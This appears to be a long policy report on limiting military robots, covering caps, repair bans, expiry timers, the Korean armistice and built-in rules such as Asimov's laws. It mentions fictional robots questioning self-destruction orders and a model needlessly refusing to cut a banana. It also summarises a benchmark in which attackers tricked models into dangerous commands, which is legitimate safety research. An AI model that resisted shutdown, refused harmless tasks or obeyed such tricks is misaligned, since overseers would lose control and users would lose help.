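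CNAS therefore also suggests limiting features that people can see and owners cannot easily change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. If states feared swarms of small antipersonnel drones, they could prohibit all small armed drones, whether or not a person controls them. Cold War treaties did the same when they banned whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads. But states would have to give up remotely operated weapons they value. Weight is also easier to check than range, because inspectors can weigh an empty vehicle, but its range depends on how much fuel and cargo it carries, and an owner can swap one for the other.

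Controls on components might work where nobody can count the finished weapons. Only a few suppliers make the equipment needed to produce advanced chips, and in 2020 the United States used that dependence to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan. CNAS warns that such controls also push the target to develop its own supply. They would limit small drones even less, because many can run on the ordinary processors found in consumer electronics, and motors, batteries and cameras have even more civilian uses.

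Existing export controls target larger machines. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 34 countries when Altmann reviewed it, applies its strictest rule to uncrewed aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. It does not limit what its members build for themselves, so Altmann thought export controls could delay the spread of armed drones but not replace a treaty. Kallenborn suggests in the podcast that the United Nations could extend Resolution 1540 to cover swarms. The resolution requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Extending it might reduce smuggling, but it would not shrink national arsenals.

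A cap is most likely to work for robots that, like the battleships limited by treaty in 1922, are large, expensive, slow to build and held by only a few states. Uncrewed combat aircraft and armed ground vehicles weighing several tons come closest to this description. States would have to cap even these before their armies depended on them, since military value is the strongest reason to refuse a limit, according to CNAS. A ban on drones below a certain size would be easier to verify than a cap on their number, but armies at war now use up thousands of small drones a day and would have to stop.

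## Could building and repairing robots be restricted during a war?

Armies at war repair weapons as close to the fighting as they safely can, because a machine sent back to a distant factory may be gone for months. In Ukraine, workshops for robots have sprung up along the 1,200-kilometer front, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. In one workshop, mechanics of the Third Army Corps prepare four-wheeled robots that carry 20 kilograms of explosives toward enemy dugouts. Operators steer the corps' robots from a command center, so they are not autonomous weapons, but autonomous ones would break down in the same ways and need the same mechanics.

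### Workshops near the front

The Ukrainian news report *Болото, оптоволокно и еще 70 тысяч на доработки* (24 Канал) describes the workshop of the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion. Motors burn out after robots get stuck in mud, and fiber-optic cable left behind by drones winds around their wheels and tracks. Spare parts take so long to arrive that the mechanics take them from other damaged robots, sometimes using two or three to restore one. The robots last anywhere from ten minutes to several months.

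The same mechanics also finish new robots. They say a robot can rarely go straight from the manufacturer to a mission. They add satellite links, night cameras and sometimes armor, which costs another 60,000 to 70,000 hryvnias, or roughly $1,600.

Some brigades build their own robots. Fanatik's *Războiul din Ucraina, într-o nouă fază SF, după folosirea dronelor*, which relays a Kyiv Post article, describes a hidden workshop where about a dozen soldiers of the Khartia Brigade make the frames and axles themselves and buy motors, batteries and electronics, often from China. Each robot costs about $5,500. When the enemy knocks one out, around 90 percent of its parts survive, and the soldiers sometimes send it out again the same day. The 90 percent figure comes from a press visit and presumably leaves out robots that nobody could bring back.

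Ukrainian units and volunteers also 3D-print plastic parts, such as drone frames and camera mounts. In April 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to extend 3D printing to operational units by 2026 and to seek the right to repair its own equipment, a right that contracts with manufacturers often restrict.

A lack of standard parts already limits repair in Ukraine. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* reports about 550 models from 270 manufacturers, with different motors, power connectors, nuts and bolts. Parts salvaged from a wreck are therefore useful mainly for repairing the same model. An army that standardized its robots would be able to repair more of them with parts from the same number of wrecks.

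Armed robots need frequent maintenance. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian claim that a single remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, with soldiers maintaining and reloading it every 48 hours. A treaty banning all maintenance near the front might have ended the mission after two days.

### Israel's tanks in 1973

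Repair can matter most to the side with fewer machines. Israel had about 250 tanks in the Sinai when Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973. Within 24 hours, 150 to 160 of them were out of action, according to Chris Intel Corner (2015), a blog discussing a declassified CIA study of the war. Many returned to service within hours or days. Modern War Institute's *Reconstitution Under Fire* says that Israeli brigades sent teams forward at night, at great risk, to recover damaged tanks.

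Israeli crews and technicians repaired tanks around the clock on the Golan Heights, where by one account 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones. Books in Progress, drawing on a 2019 paper by the American colonel James Powell, describes this approach to maintenance as pivotal and reports that neither the Syrian nor the Egyptian army recovered and repaired its own tanks. By a commonly quoted estimate for the whole war, Israel lost about 400 tanks for good and returned another 600 to battle, a repair rate of 60 percent.

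Israel had other advantages, including well-trained crews and reserves that arrived within days, so repair alone does not explain the outcome. But a ban on battlefield repair would have hurt Israel more than its enemies, who did little of it.

### A minefield that closes its own gaps

Engineers sometimes use "repair" for a group of machines as well as a single one. In June 2000, DARPA began work on the Self-Healing Minefield, a network of anti-tank mines that could move. An army normally crosses a minefield by clearing a lane and driving through it. When these mines detected a lane, each calculated a response, and some fired small rockets to hop into it.

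*Self-healing minefield* (2004), a conference paper on the program, reports a demonstration with 100 mines at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, in April 2003. The mines worked out their relative positions without satellite navigation, and each carried eight rockets that could fire independently. The Register's *The self-healing, self-hopping landmine* gives a range of up to 30 meters per hop, while *Mobile Minefield* (2003) mentions hundreds of meters. Both could be right if the larger figure covers several hops.

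DARPA wanted an anti-tank minefield that would not need antipersonnel mines to protect it. Human Rights Watch compiled budget figures that total about $30 million for this and related projects from 1999 to 2001, including the amount requested for 2001.

The US military apparently never fielded the system. *U.S. Moving to Temporary Mines* (2004) found no indication of whether the military intended to pursue it. The Army later ended Scorpion, another smart minefield, because it was too expensive, according to a U.S. Army budget document. *A new way of thinking* (Stark, 2017) describes a newer project, then at an early stage, in which sensors would alert a soldier, who would decide how to respond. Its network is "self-repairing" only in that the other sensors keep communicating when one fails.

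In both projects, the surviving machines rearrange themselves, but the destroyed ones are not repaired or replaced. If the enemy destroys ten mines, the others spread out to cover the gap. DARPA expected an attacker to get through eventually by using up the mines around the lane. A drone swarm that loses ten drones likewise closes ranks with those it has left. Neither system adds machines to the force, so there is no reason for a limit on repair to cover them.

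### Four possible rules

In the opening example, a force of 1,000 robots ended the month with 950. During that month, mechanics repaired 200 robots, a factory delivered 100 and robots at the depot built 50. The table applies four possible rules to that month.

| Rule | Purpose | Hard case | What an inspector could see | Robots left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new robots after fighting starts | Make the opening stock final | One robot rebuilt from two wrecks | Factory deliveries and serial numbers | 800 |
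| No robot may build a robot | Keep growth dependent on people | A robot that fits a new arm to another robot | Assembly machines, and whether people work there during a visit | 900 |
| No repair in the combat zone | Make losses last longer | A battery change | Workshops and recovery vehicles | 750, until repaired robots return from outside the zone |
| Repair only by people | Stop a force from maintaining itself | A mechanic who watches while a robot swaps an arm | Mechanics and tools, but not who did last night's work | 950 |

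A ban on new robots could still let a workshop build one working robot from two wrecks if each robot's identity were tied to its hull. The repair would turn two registered robots into one, so the total would never rise above the number at the start of the ban. But a brigade that makes its own hulls could weld a new one and stamp an old number on it. The ban would also have to bind countries outside the war, or an ally could build robots and donate them.

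Drafters could again use the hull to separate repair from building in the rule against robots building robots. A machine could then replace any part of another robot except the hull, such as an arm. Factories that people run would need an exemption.

If a ban on repair in the combat zone covered changing batteries, it would in effect limit each robot to one trip. A treaty could list the items soldiers may replace, such as batteries, tires and ammunition, or permit any job that takes less than ten minutes. Engineers would respond to a time limit by designing motors and guns that soldiers can swap as quickly as a battery. The zone would also move with the front, and an army could haul its wrecks to a workshop just outside it, which would delay repairs without reducing the number of robots the army eventually got back.

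Requiring people to do the repairs would change nothing in the example, because mechanics already do them. If each repair takes 12 hours of work and a mechanic works 10 hours a day, eight mechanics can repair 200 robots in a month. An army with 100,000 robots and the same rate of loss would need 800 mechanics, which is still few for an army of that size. The rule would matter only if there were so many robots, or so few people, that a shortage of mechanics limited the size of the force.

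### The Korean armistice

The armistice that stopped the Korean War on 27 July 1953 limited the replacement of weapons while two armies still faced each other. Paragraph 13(d), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953), barred both sides from bringing additional combat aircraft, armored vehicles, weapons or ammunition into Korea. They could replace items lost or worn out during the armistice piece for piece with ones "of the same effectiveness and the same type". Replacements had to enter through named ports, and each side had to report every shipment and account for the old items.

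Officers from four countries supervised the rule. The American-led United Nations Command had nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese side had nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula* describes several reasons why the supervision failed:

- Inspectors could work regularly at only five ports of entry on each side, and the parties chose these themselves. In the North, trains from China passed through a tunnel on the way to one inspected station, so crews could reload them out of sight. *Time* magazine reported that a new railway line bypassed another checkpoint.
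- Inspectors at northern stations had to announce their visits up to two hours ahead, and usually found the station empty.
- Votes on sending a team to investigate a suspected violation could end in a tie, two against two.
- The agreement contained no effective penalty for a violation.

In October 1953 a team went to the airfield at Ŭiju, near the Chinese border, to check a report that North Korea had brought in jet fighters in crates after the armistice. The team's Swedish and Swiss officers saw camouflaged jets but could not examine them or read the flight records, and they left without knowing when the planes had arrived. An inspector looking at a robot would face the same problem, because a robot that arrived yesterday may look just like one that arrived before the war.

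The southern side also fell short. It reported some shipments carelessly, and about 80 tons of goods arrived every day in the port of Pusan alone, too much to inspect in detail. From April 1954 it imposed restrictions like those in the North. The United Nations Command ended the inspections in 1956 and suspended paragraph 13(d) on 21 June 1957, accusing the North of bringing in new types of weapons. By early 1958 it had stationed nuclear artillery and missiles in South Korea. Neither side was willing to keep its army at the technology of 1953, as the rule on replacing weapons with the same type would have required.

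Paragraph 13(d) did not limit repair. An army could repair a damaged tank inside Korea as often as it liked, and it remained unclear whether spare parts counted as replacements. The negotiators did argue over one limit on repair, a United Nations Command proposal to stop the other side from building and restoring airfields. Korean War Online describes that dispute as just as spirited as the one over prisoners of war. The final agreement contains no such limit.

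Checking ports at least made sense in Korea, since both armies got most of their heavy weapons from abroad. But it would miss a robot if soldiers welded its frame near the front and its motors arrived as civilian goods.

### Repairs in a neutral port

The law of naval war already limits some repairs during wartime. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on neutral powers in naval war, a warship in a neutral port may make only the repairs it needs to be seaworthy. It may not add to its fighting power, and the neutral country decides which repairs are necessary.

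In December 1939 the damaged German warship *Admiral Graf Spee* put into Montevideo. Her captain asked for about two weeks to make repairs, but Uruguay allowed 72 hours, and he scuttled the ship rather than face the British warships he expected outside. Uruguay could enforce the limit because it controlled the harbor and could see the ship. A similar limit on repairing robots would be harder to enforce because no neutral country controls the workshops behind the front.

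The distinction between seaworthiness and fighting power might still be useful for robots. A treaty could let mechanics repair the parts a robot needs to move, so that it can clear a road or carry wounded soldiers, but not its gun or targeting sensors. An inspector could see whether a robot had a gun but couldn't tell whether the gun was a replacement.

### Mines that expire

The CCW's amended protocol on mines builds its limit into the weapon, so it does not rely on wartime inspection. It entered into force in 1998, and the United States ratified it the following year, according to *Detritus of Conflict* (2003). The protocol applies its strictest time limits to antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, and to those that soldiers lay outside marked and guarded areas. At least 90 percent of the activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup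 that deactivates it permanently, for example when its battery runs down. After 120 days, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work.

Up to 1,000 of every 10,000 such mines may therefore remain after a month, and up to ten may still be dangerous after four months. For anti-vehicle mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, the protocol requires similar devices only as far as feasible.

These limits are compatible with military use. In a 2001 study, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that American mines with both features were militarily advantageous and safe. But an army has a reason to limit how long its mines last, since old mines can block its own advance, and it has no such reason to want its robots to stop working.

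An expiry timer on robots could nevertheless have a large effect. In the earlier model, a force with 100 deliveries a day settled at 8,000 robots if it repaired three quarters of its losses. If every robot shut down permanently 30 days after entering service, even if it had been repaired, the force would settle at about 2,500. The effect on self-copying robots would be greater. In a population that doubles every 30 days, each robot makes only about 0.7 copies of itself in that time, so a 30-day timer would make the population die out even without combat losses. To sustain the population, each robot would have to last at least 43 days.

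A timer is also easier to defeat in a robot than in a mine, because soldiers handle a robot every few days, while nobody goes back to a scattered mine to change its battery. The timer would have to disable something soldiers could not replace, such as a sealed processor, and the treaty would then need to control spare processors. If the robots copied themselves, an engineer who deleted the timer from the blueprint would remove it from every later copy. Adjustable timers would be weaker still, because an owner who can shorten a weapon's life by radio can probably lengthen it too. Military Times' *Army researchers building smart landmines for future combat* (2019) reports plans for mines whose self-destruct mechanisms soldiers could modify remotely.

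### Objections and replies

Commanders would object that they cannot leave repairable robots unused while soldiers die doing the robots' work. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, including supply runs, evacuations and combat. Military necessity does not excuse a state from a treaty rule that makes no exception for it, because states are supposed to weigh such needs before they agree, but it does give them a strong reason to refuse the rule in the first place. Exempting unarmed robots would answer part of the objection, though mechanics can fit a machine gun to many supply robots.

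Verification would be harder than in Korea, where the fighting had stopped. Soldiers hide their workshops because the enemy bombs them, so a list of inspected workshops would also be a list of targets. The best substitute for inspection is probably examining the wrecks that each side captures. During the Second World War, Allied analysts estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. Their estimate for August 1942 was 327 tanks, compared with 342 in German records and 1,550 in conventional intelligence estimates. A captured robot with an unregistered serial number, or with a chip made after the war began, would be evidence of new production. Captured robots would reveal little about repair, however, and a state that expected this check could remove or reuse the numbers.

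A wartime freeze would also favor whichever side started with more robots. If one side has 4,000 and the other has 1,000, a ban on building and repair prevents the smaller side from catching up. Israel, which was outnumbered in the 1973 war, would have had strong reason to reject such a rule. An equal peacetime cap would remove the imbalance in robots but not in soldiers, artillery or aircraft, and a country with fewer of these may want more robots to compensate.

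States that expected a freeze would stockpile first. The army in the example repairs 200 robots a month. If it had to fight for six months without repairs, it might want 1,200 extra robots in storage, more than its original force. Without a peacetime cap, a ban on repair could make arsenals larger. Expiry timers would help if they started when the factory finished the robot, because stockpiled robots would then expire in storage. Timers would also not require inspectors at the front, since states could examine the design and test samples in peacetime. But a state whose robots were close to expiry would have a reason to attack while they still worked.

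Some restraint might come from reciprocity, with each side complying as long as the other does. Fear of retaliation helped keep Germany and Britain from using poison gas against each other in the Second World War. But an army notices a gas attack at once, while it may never learn how often an enemy robot has been repaired. Reciprocity would work better for a rule whose violation the enemy could notice, such as a ban on depots that produce robots in large numbers.

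A ban on machine reproduction that left human repair alone would avoid most of these objections. Commanders would keep their mechanics, and the side with fewer robots could still recover its losses. States would have no new reason to stockpile and would give up nothing they use today. In peacetime, inspectors could look for tests of machines that assemble armed robots without people, although a secret program might escape them. The ban would not slow a country that built 10,000 robots a month in factories run by people. It would be hardest to maintain in a long war, when a country running out of mechanics would gain the most from letting robots do their work.

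## How do such limits compare with Asimov's laws and other rules built into robots?

A state that promised not to let its robots build or repair one another could try to write that promise into their software. Most people know the idea of a built-in rule from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who set out three laws of robotics in his 1942 story "Runaround":

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.
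2. A robot must obey orders from people, unless an order conflicts with the first law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first or second law.

In Asimov's stories, engineers build these laws into every robot's brain. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for computer engineers, Clarke (1993) treats the stories as thought experiments about whether such rules could control real machines.

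### Why a weapon cannot obey the first law

An army puts a machine gun on a robot so that it can injure people, which Asimov's first law forbids. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, makes this point about the Reaper drone and its missiles. He adds that armies don't want the other two laws either. The second law would make a robot obey any human, including the enemy. The third would make it protect itself, but armies send robots on dangerous missions because they are willing to lose them.

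The First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction would cause trouble even for an unarmed robot. A supply robot that saw a soldier on its own side about to shoot an enemy would have to intervene. An army could avoid this by programming a narrower meaning of "human". Singer recalls that robots in one of Asimov's stories recognize only a certain group of people as human and carry out genocide while following the laws.

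The first law might not even stop a robot from building weapons. Clarke describes a story in which a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it. The drinker dies, although neither robot knows it is taking part in a poisoning. A character concludes that the law covers only harm a robot knows about. The robots at the forward depot in the example could likewise assemble armed copies without knowing what the guns are for.

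### Self-preservation and repair

The third law, self-preservation, could favor self-repair, since a robot with a broken track can't easily get out of danger. A treaty limit on repair might forbid it from fixing the track. Under Asimov's laws, a person could settle the conflict by ordering the robot not to repair itself, because obedience outranks self-preservation. But Clarke points out that the laws don't rank one person's orders above another's, so another soldier could order the repair.

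In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury faces a similar conflict between a weakly worded order to fetch a vital material and an unusually strong drive to protect itself from the danger nearby. It circles at the distance where the two balance, until a man puts himself in danger and the first law overrides both. A military robot with a weak ban on repair and a strong drive to preserve itself might similarly get stuck driving back and forth outside a workshop.

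In Asimov's later novels, some robots question an order to destroy themselves. Robots like that would make a cap harder to enforce, because a state that exceeds it has to scrap machines.

### Laws about making and rebuilding robots

None of Asimov's three laws mentions reproduction. Clarke added a "Procreation Law", which forbids a robot to help design or manufacture any robot whose actions are not subject to the laws. He saw that the stories need this rule because every robot has to be subject to the laws and other robots would probably do much of the building. He offered his longer list partly as a warning that any realistic set of rules would be much more complicated than Asimov's, and that a political process would probably produce vague principles that nobody could program.

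The procreation law controls what kind of robot a robot may build, but not how many. A robot population that obeyed it could double every month, as long as the blueprint included the rules and every copy received them. The law would stop the depot from building armed robots only because an armed robot cannot obey the first law. If an army replaced the first law with a rule to follow the law of war, the depot could continue building them.

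The Japanese comics artist Osamu Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, gave his fictional robots a different set of laws. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written site, one of them forbids a robot to reassemble a robot that a human has taken apart. People could still rebuild it, as they could under a wartime rule that only people may repair robots. But Tezuka's law would not apply to a robot that another robot had blown up. Another of his laws lets robots make anything except money, so it presumably allows them to make more robots.

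Harry Harrison took the opposite approach in "The Fourth Law of Robotics", a story for an anthology in Asimov's honor. His law requires a robot to reproduce, as long as this does not interfere with the first three laws. Robots that followed it would multiply until someone ordered them to stop. Tezuka's and Harrison's laws are fictional, while Clarke's came from an analysis of what Asimov's system would need to work.

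### Rules for real military robots

Engineers who propose rules for actual weapons have to drop Asimov's first law and instead try to control what the robot attacks. John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory, suggested in 2007 that robots could attack enemy weapons on their own but should ask a human operator before attacking people. The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* quotes his summary: "Let machines target other machines, and let men target men." Canning noted that some weapons already choose their own targets, such as a seabed device that torpedoes submarines but ignores surface ships. He also suggested that robots use nonlethal means to make soldiers abandon their weapons, and then destroy the weapons.

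The idea is harder to apply when somebody is holding the weapon. Canning quoted an American military lawyer who saw no legal difference, in many situations, between targeting a gun and targeting the person with it. The Register concludes that a robot could decide by itself to destroy a rifle and treat the soldier's death as collateral damage. If so, the rule would give armed soldiers hardly any protection. The Register also doubts that an air-defense system could tell a crewed jet from a missile and still have time to ask permission.

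Canning's rule would make repair and reproduction more important, because robots would probably suffer more of the losses. Under the rule, a robot would need permission to attack the mechanics in a repair shop but could freely attack a depot where robots worked alone. An army facing such robots would therefore have a reason to keep a few people in its depots, even if the work did not require them.

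Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. According to GCN's *The ethics of robot warriors*, he first defined the set of all lethal actions a robot could take, then applied constraints from the Geneva Conventions and other widely accepted norms to find the permissible ones. The governor sits between the weapon and the software that chooses the robot's actions.

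1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor compares the attack with a list of prohibitions, such as attacking civilians or soldiers who have surrendered. A single violation blocks it.
3. The governor checks whether the robot's orders call for force against this target. If they don't, it blocks the attack.
4. The governor estimates the harm to civilians from the available weapons and firing positions. It looks for an option that keeps this harm low enough in relation to the military gain, and blocks the attack if it finds none.
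5. If the attack passes every check, the governor permits the robot to fire.

Suppose one of the ground robots faces a gunman standing in front of a school. The attack might pass steps 2 and 3 but fail at step 4, unless the robot could move and fire from another angle.

Arkin's goal was a robot that breaks the law of war less often than human soldiers do, not a perfect one. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) adopt this goal in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy. They say the standard appears low, but warn that programming a robot to follow the law may be harder than it sounds. Comparing robots with soldiers is fairer than demanding perfection, but the governor still depends on what the robot perceives. If its software mistakes a farmer with a shovel for a gunman, the later checks will rely on that mistake.

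The governor also applies only to lethal actions, so a robot could copy itself repeatedly without triggering it. Engineers could add a check that blocks the assembly of new robots, though the owner could still remove it. Such a check should be easier to program than a test for civilians, because a machine can identify a standard part more reliably than a person's intentions.

### What the halting problem rules out

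Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that a robot cannot always find the right choice, even when it has all the relevant information. In their main example, an engineer suspected of malice delivers software for a railway switch, together with its complete code. A robot must check whether the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. The robot should keep the engineer in custody if it could and release her if not, so the code determines the right decision.

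The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a program *A* could, someone could write a program *A*′ that uses *A* to predict whether a given program stops when it receives its own code as input. *A*′ then does the opposite, running forever if *A* predicts that the program will stop and stopping if *A* predicts that it will not. When *A*′ receives its own code, it stops if and only if it does not stop, so *A* cannot exist.

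Englert and colleagues connect this result to the railway as follows.

1. Take any program *B* and any input *y*.
2. Write switch software that receives a signal *n* bits long and runs the first *n* steps of *B* on *y*.
3. Make the software misdirect the train only if *B* stops within those steps.

Some signal will cause an accident if program *B* eventually stops, but none will if *B* runs forever. A robot that could judge all such software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Requiring fast software would not help, because each run of the switch software already finishes quickly. In a military version, drones land on suspicious vehicles, read their autopilots' code, and must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious.

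The proof assumes that the robot can compute no more than Turing's idealized machine, and that it must judge every possible program correctly. Englert and colleagues accept that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about what humans can do, so the proof does not show how often a robot would fail or whether a soldier would do better. A governor could hold fire whenever it could not reach a decision. That would prevent wrongful killing in those cases, but it would let some of the malicious vehicles drive on.

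The result may matter more for inspecting robots than for their conduct in battle. It means that no general tool can determine, for every program, whether the program can ever reach a particular instruction, and an inspector might ask this about an instruction that starts building a copy. A manufacturer may still be able to prove that one particular program is safe, and Englert and colleagues would require a computer-checkable proof before anyone approves the robot. The proof would apply only to the version the manufacturer submitted.

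They also worry that a government might use their theorem to excuse a war crime as a mathematically unavoidable error. They would prefer that nobody develop lethal autonomous weapons.

### Robot constitutions

In 2009, Singer quoted a roboticist who dismissed Asimov's laws because they were in English and nobody knew how to program that. Large language models have largely removed this objection, since they can take rules in ordinary language. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested such rules at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They place a set of rules, which they call a "constitution", at the start of the model's prompt. They also suggest giving a robot a separate "safety brain" that checks each command against the constitution before the body carries it out, but they did not build the full system.

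Their test, the ASIMOV benchmark, draws on pictures from homes and offices, injury reports from American hospitals, and moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. AI models added dangers to the pictures, such as a small child beside a robot or a chainsaw on a table, and wrote instructions for each scene. People then voted on whether instructions were undesirable. The test set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. The score is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the label.

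The team compared 339 constitutions on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested an "adversary" mode, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow its constitution.

| Rules given to the model | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

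Guessing would score about 50 percent. Without a constitution, the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable instead of whether it broke a rule, so the results in the top row are not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the best constitution scored only about four percentage points higher than having none in normal mode, though its advantage was much larger in adversary mode. It was also almost 300,000 characters long, which is a lot for people to review. Automatic amendments improved many constitutions but not Asimov's laws, whose average fell to 67.7 percent after ten rounds.

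Sermanet and colleagues also tested seven driving situations in which attackers had tricked a model into giving dangerous commands, such as hitting a pedestrian. With several of the constitutions, the model caught all seven commands. It also did so without a constitution when its prompt told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real.

These results show that a model can often recognize a dangerous instruction in a kitchen or on a road. In the main benchmark, the model only answers questions. It does not have to aim a weapon or act on a blurred picture under fire. The scenes are mostly domestic, with no soldiers trying to surrender and no fighters posing as civilians. The labels record what people consider desirable, which is a different standard from the law of war, since that law permits some killing. Newer models may score higher, but the same questions would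 still not test how a model acts in combat or whether it follows the law of war.

A single score also doesn't show how serious the errors are. At 87.7 percent, the model disagrees with people in about one case in eight. In a live demonstration, one model objected to cutting a banana because it was fragile, a harmless mistake compared with shooting a child. Sermanet and colleagues state that their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

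The adversary mode also does not account for a hostile owner editing the constitution. It tells the model to keep following the text, but a commander who disliked a rule would probably delete it. The researchers suggest regularly comparing a digital fingerprint of the text with that of an official version on a trusted server, but in an army, the commander's own side would probably run that server.

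### Built-in rules and limits on states

| | Built-in rule | Limit on states |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The robot, through the people who write and maintain its software | The state and, through its law, manufacturers and commanders |
| What needs interpretation | What counts as a person, harm or an order in each situation | What counts as a robot, a copy or a repair |
| What inspectors can examine | Code and test behavior | Hulls, factories, depots and captured wrecks |
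| How it fails | Mistakes, conflicting rules, hacking or deletion | Cheating, loopholes or withdrawal |
| Who answers for failure | Possibly the maker, owner or commander, unless the law settles it | The state, and sometimes individuals |

A robot with a built-in rule may have to decide within seconds what counts as "repair", a question diplomats can debate for years. Testing the robot beforehand gives limited assurance. Clarke regards the impossibility of devising effective compliance tests as a major issue for complex military systems, because they face hostile and competitive environments. He adds that, as Asimov saw, the rules become even harder to check once robots design and manufacture other robots.

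Owners may also weaken a rule because it gets in their way. In another story that Clarke discusses, robots keep "rescuing" people whose work briefly exposes them to fairly harmless radiation, so officials obtain robots that must not injure anyone but need not prevent harm. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. An army would have stronger reasons than those officials to relax a rule.

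Englert and colleagues propose giving every robot a unique identity and a registered legal custodian, to establish who is responsible for a failure. Each robot would also keep a digitally signed log, so that investigators could detect later changes to it. These are duties for people, and they would make a built-in rule easier to enforce.

A treaty can also require states to build a rule into their weapons that works without inspectors, as the mine protocol does with self-destruct devices. The state remains responsible if the device is missing or fails too often.

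### A damaged robot finds a wreck

Suppose one of the example's ground robots burns out a drive motor and stops beside a wreck of the same model. The wreck's motor still works, and the damaged robot has an arm that could transfer it. No person is nearby.

Asimov's third law favors taking the motor, unless someone has ordered the robot not to. Tezuka's law allows it because the robot is not reassembling the wreck, and Clarke's procreation law doesn't apply because there is no new robot. Canning's rule and Arkin's governor concern attacks, so neither would stop the exchange. One of the constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues generated tells a robot to respect other people's property and to ask human supervisors about unfamiliar situations. A robot with that constitution might take the motor, leave it or wait for a reply by radio, depending on how the model interpreted those rules.

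Under a treaty, the treaty's terms would decide whether the repair was lawful, not the robot's interpretation. If only people may repair robots, the state has broken the rule by letting the robot repair itself, even if the robot's software allowed it. If the treaty bans only new robots, the repair is lawful because the number of hulls stays the same. Proving a violation would be difficult, because a captured robot would not show whether a mechanic or the robot itself had installed the motor.

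Now suppose the robot finds enough parts to get the wreck running as well, so that two working robots leave. Asimov's third law gives it no reason to do this, because it doesn't need the second robot to survive. Tezuka's law forbids it only if a human took the wreck apart. The procreation law permits it if the rebuilt robot is subject to the same laws, and Harrison's law might require it. A treaty that identified each robot by its hull would count this as a repair, which would be another violation if the treaty allowed only people to make repairs.

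A state could combine both approaches by designing motors that work only after a mechanic enters a code. Inspectors could test this lock on sample robots in peacetime. During a war, however, soldiers would want to bypass the lock, and the state would know how to do so because it designed it.

### Rules for the people who make robots

Singer thinks the debate about Asimov's laws distracts from the people behind the machines. He asks what code of ethics should guide a young roboticist, what engineers should refuse to build and who should be allowed to use the results. In 2010, British researchers drew up principles of this kind, which Englert and colleagues reproduce. Under these principles, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and someone should be legally responsible for each robot. But the principle against designing robots mainly to kill or harm people has an exception for national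 security, which an army could claim for all 1,000 robots in the example.

Barthelmess and Furbach (2014) argue in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* that Western fear of robots comes largely from religious tradition and memories of the industrial revolution, and that engineers need not teach Asimov's laws to ordinary robots. Military robots are different because their makers intend them to harm people, so they propose that states ban building or using robots that violate the first law. They model the ban on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits the production and use of chemical weapons and requires states to destroy their stocks.

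Under such a ban, no robot would have to understand what "harm" means. Drafters would need to leave out Asimov's words about inaction, or the ban might cover a cleaning robot that failed to rescue someone. The ban would then resemble Altmann's proposed prohibition of uncrewed armed vehicles, and would likewise allow unarmed robots to copy themselves.

Barthelmess and Furbach admit that such a ban would be very hard to monitor because anyone can easily arm a harmless drone. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention face a similar problem with chemicals that have civilian uses, and they deal with it partly by visiting declared plants. Such visits would not catch a civilian drone that soldiers arm in the field.

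## What is being negotiated on autonomous weapons, and would these limits fit?

The diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva focus on how armies may use them. They have said little about how many an army may own, and nothing about robots that copy or repair one another. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026, its 128 parties gave a group of experts two years to develop an international "instrument", which could be anything from a political declaration to a treaty.

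Nearly everyone in the talks accepts that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether that law is enough. Most states that want new law favor a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

### Who wants what

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft then under discussion a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or that search for people to target. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships.

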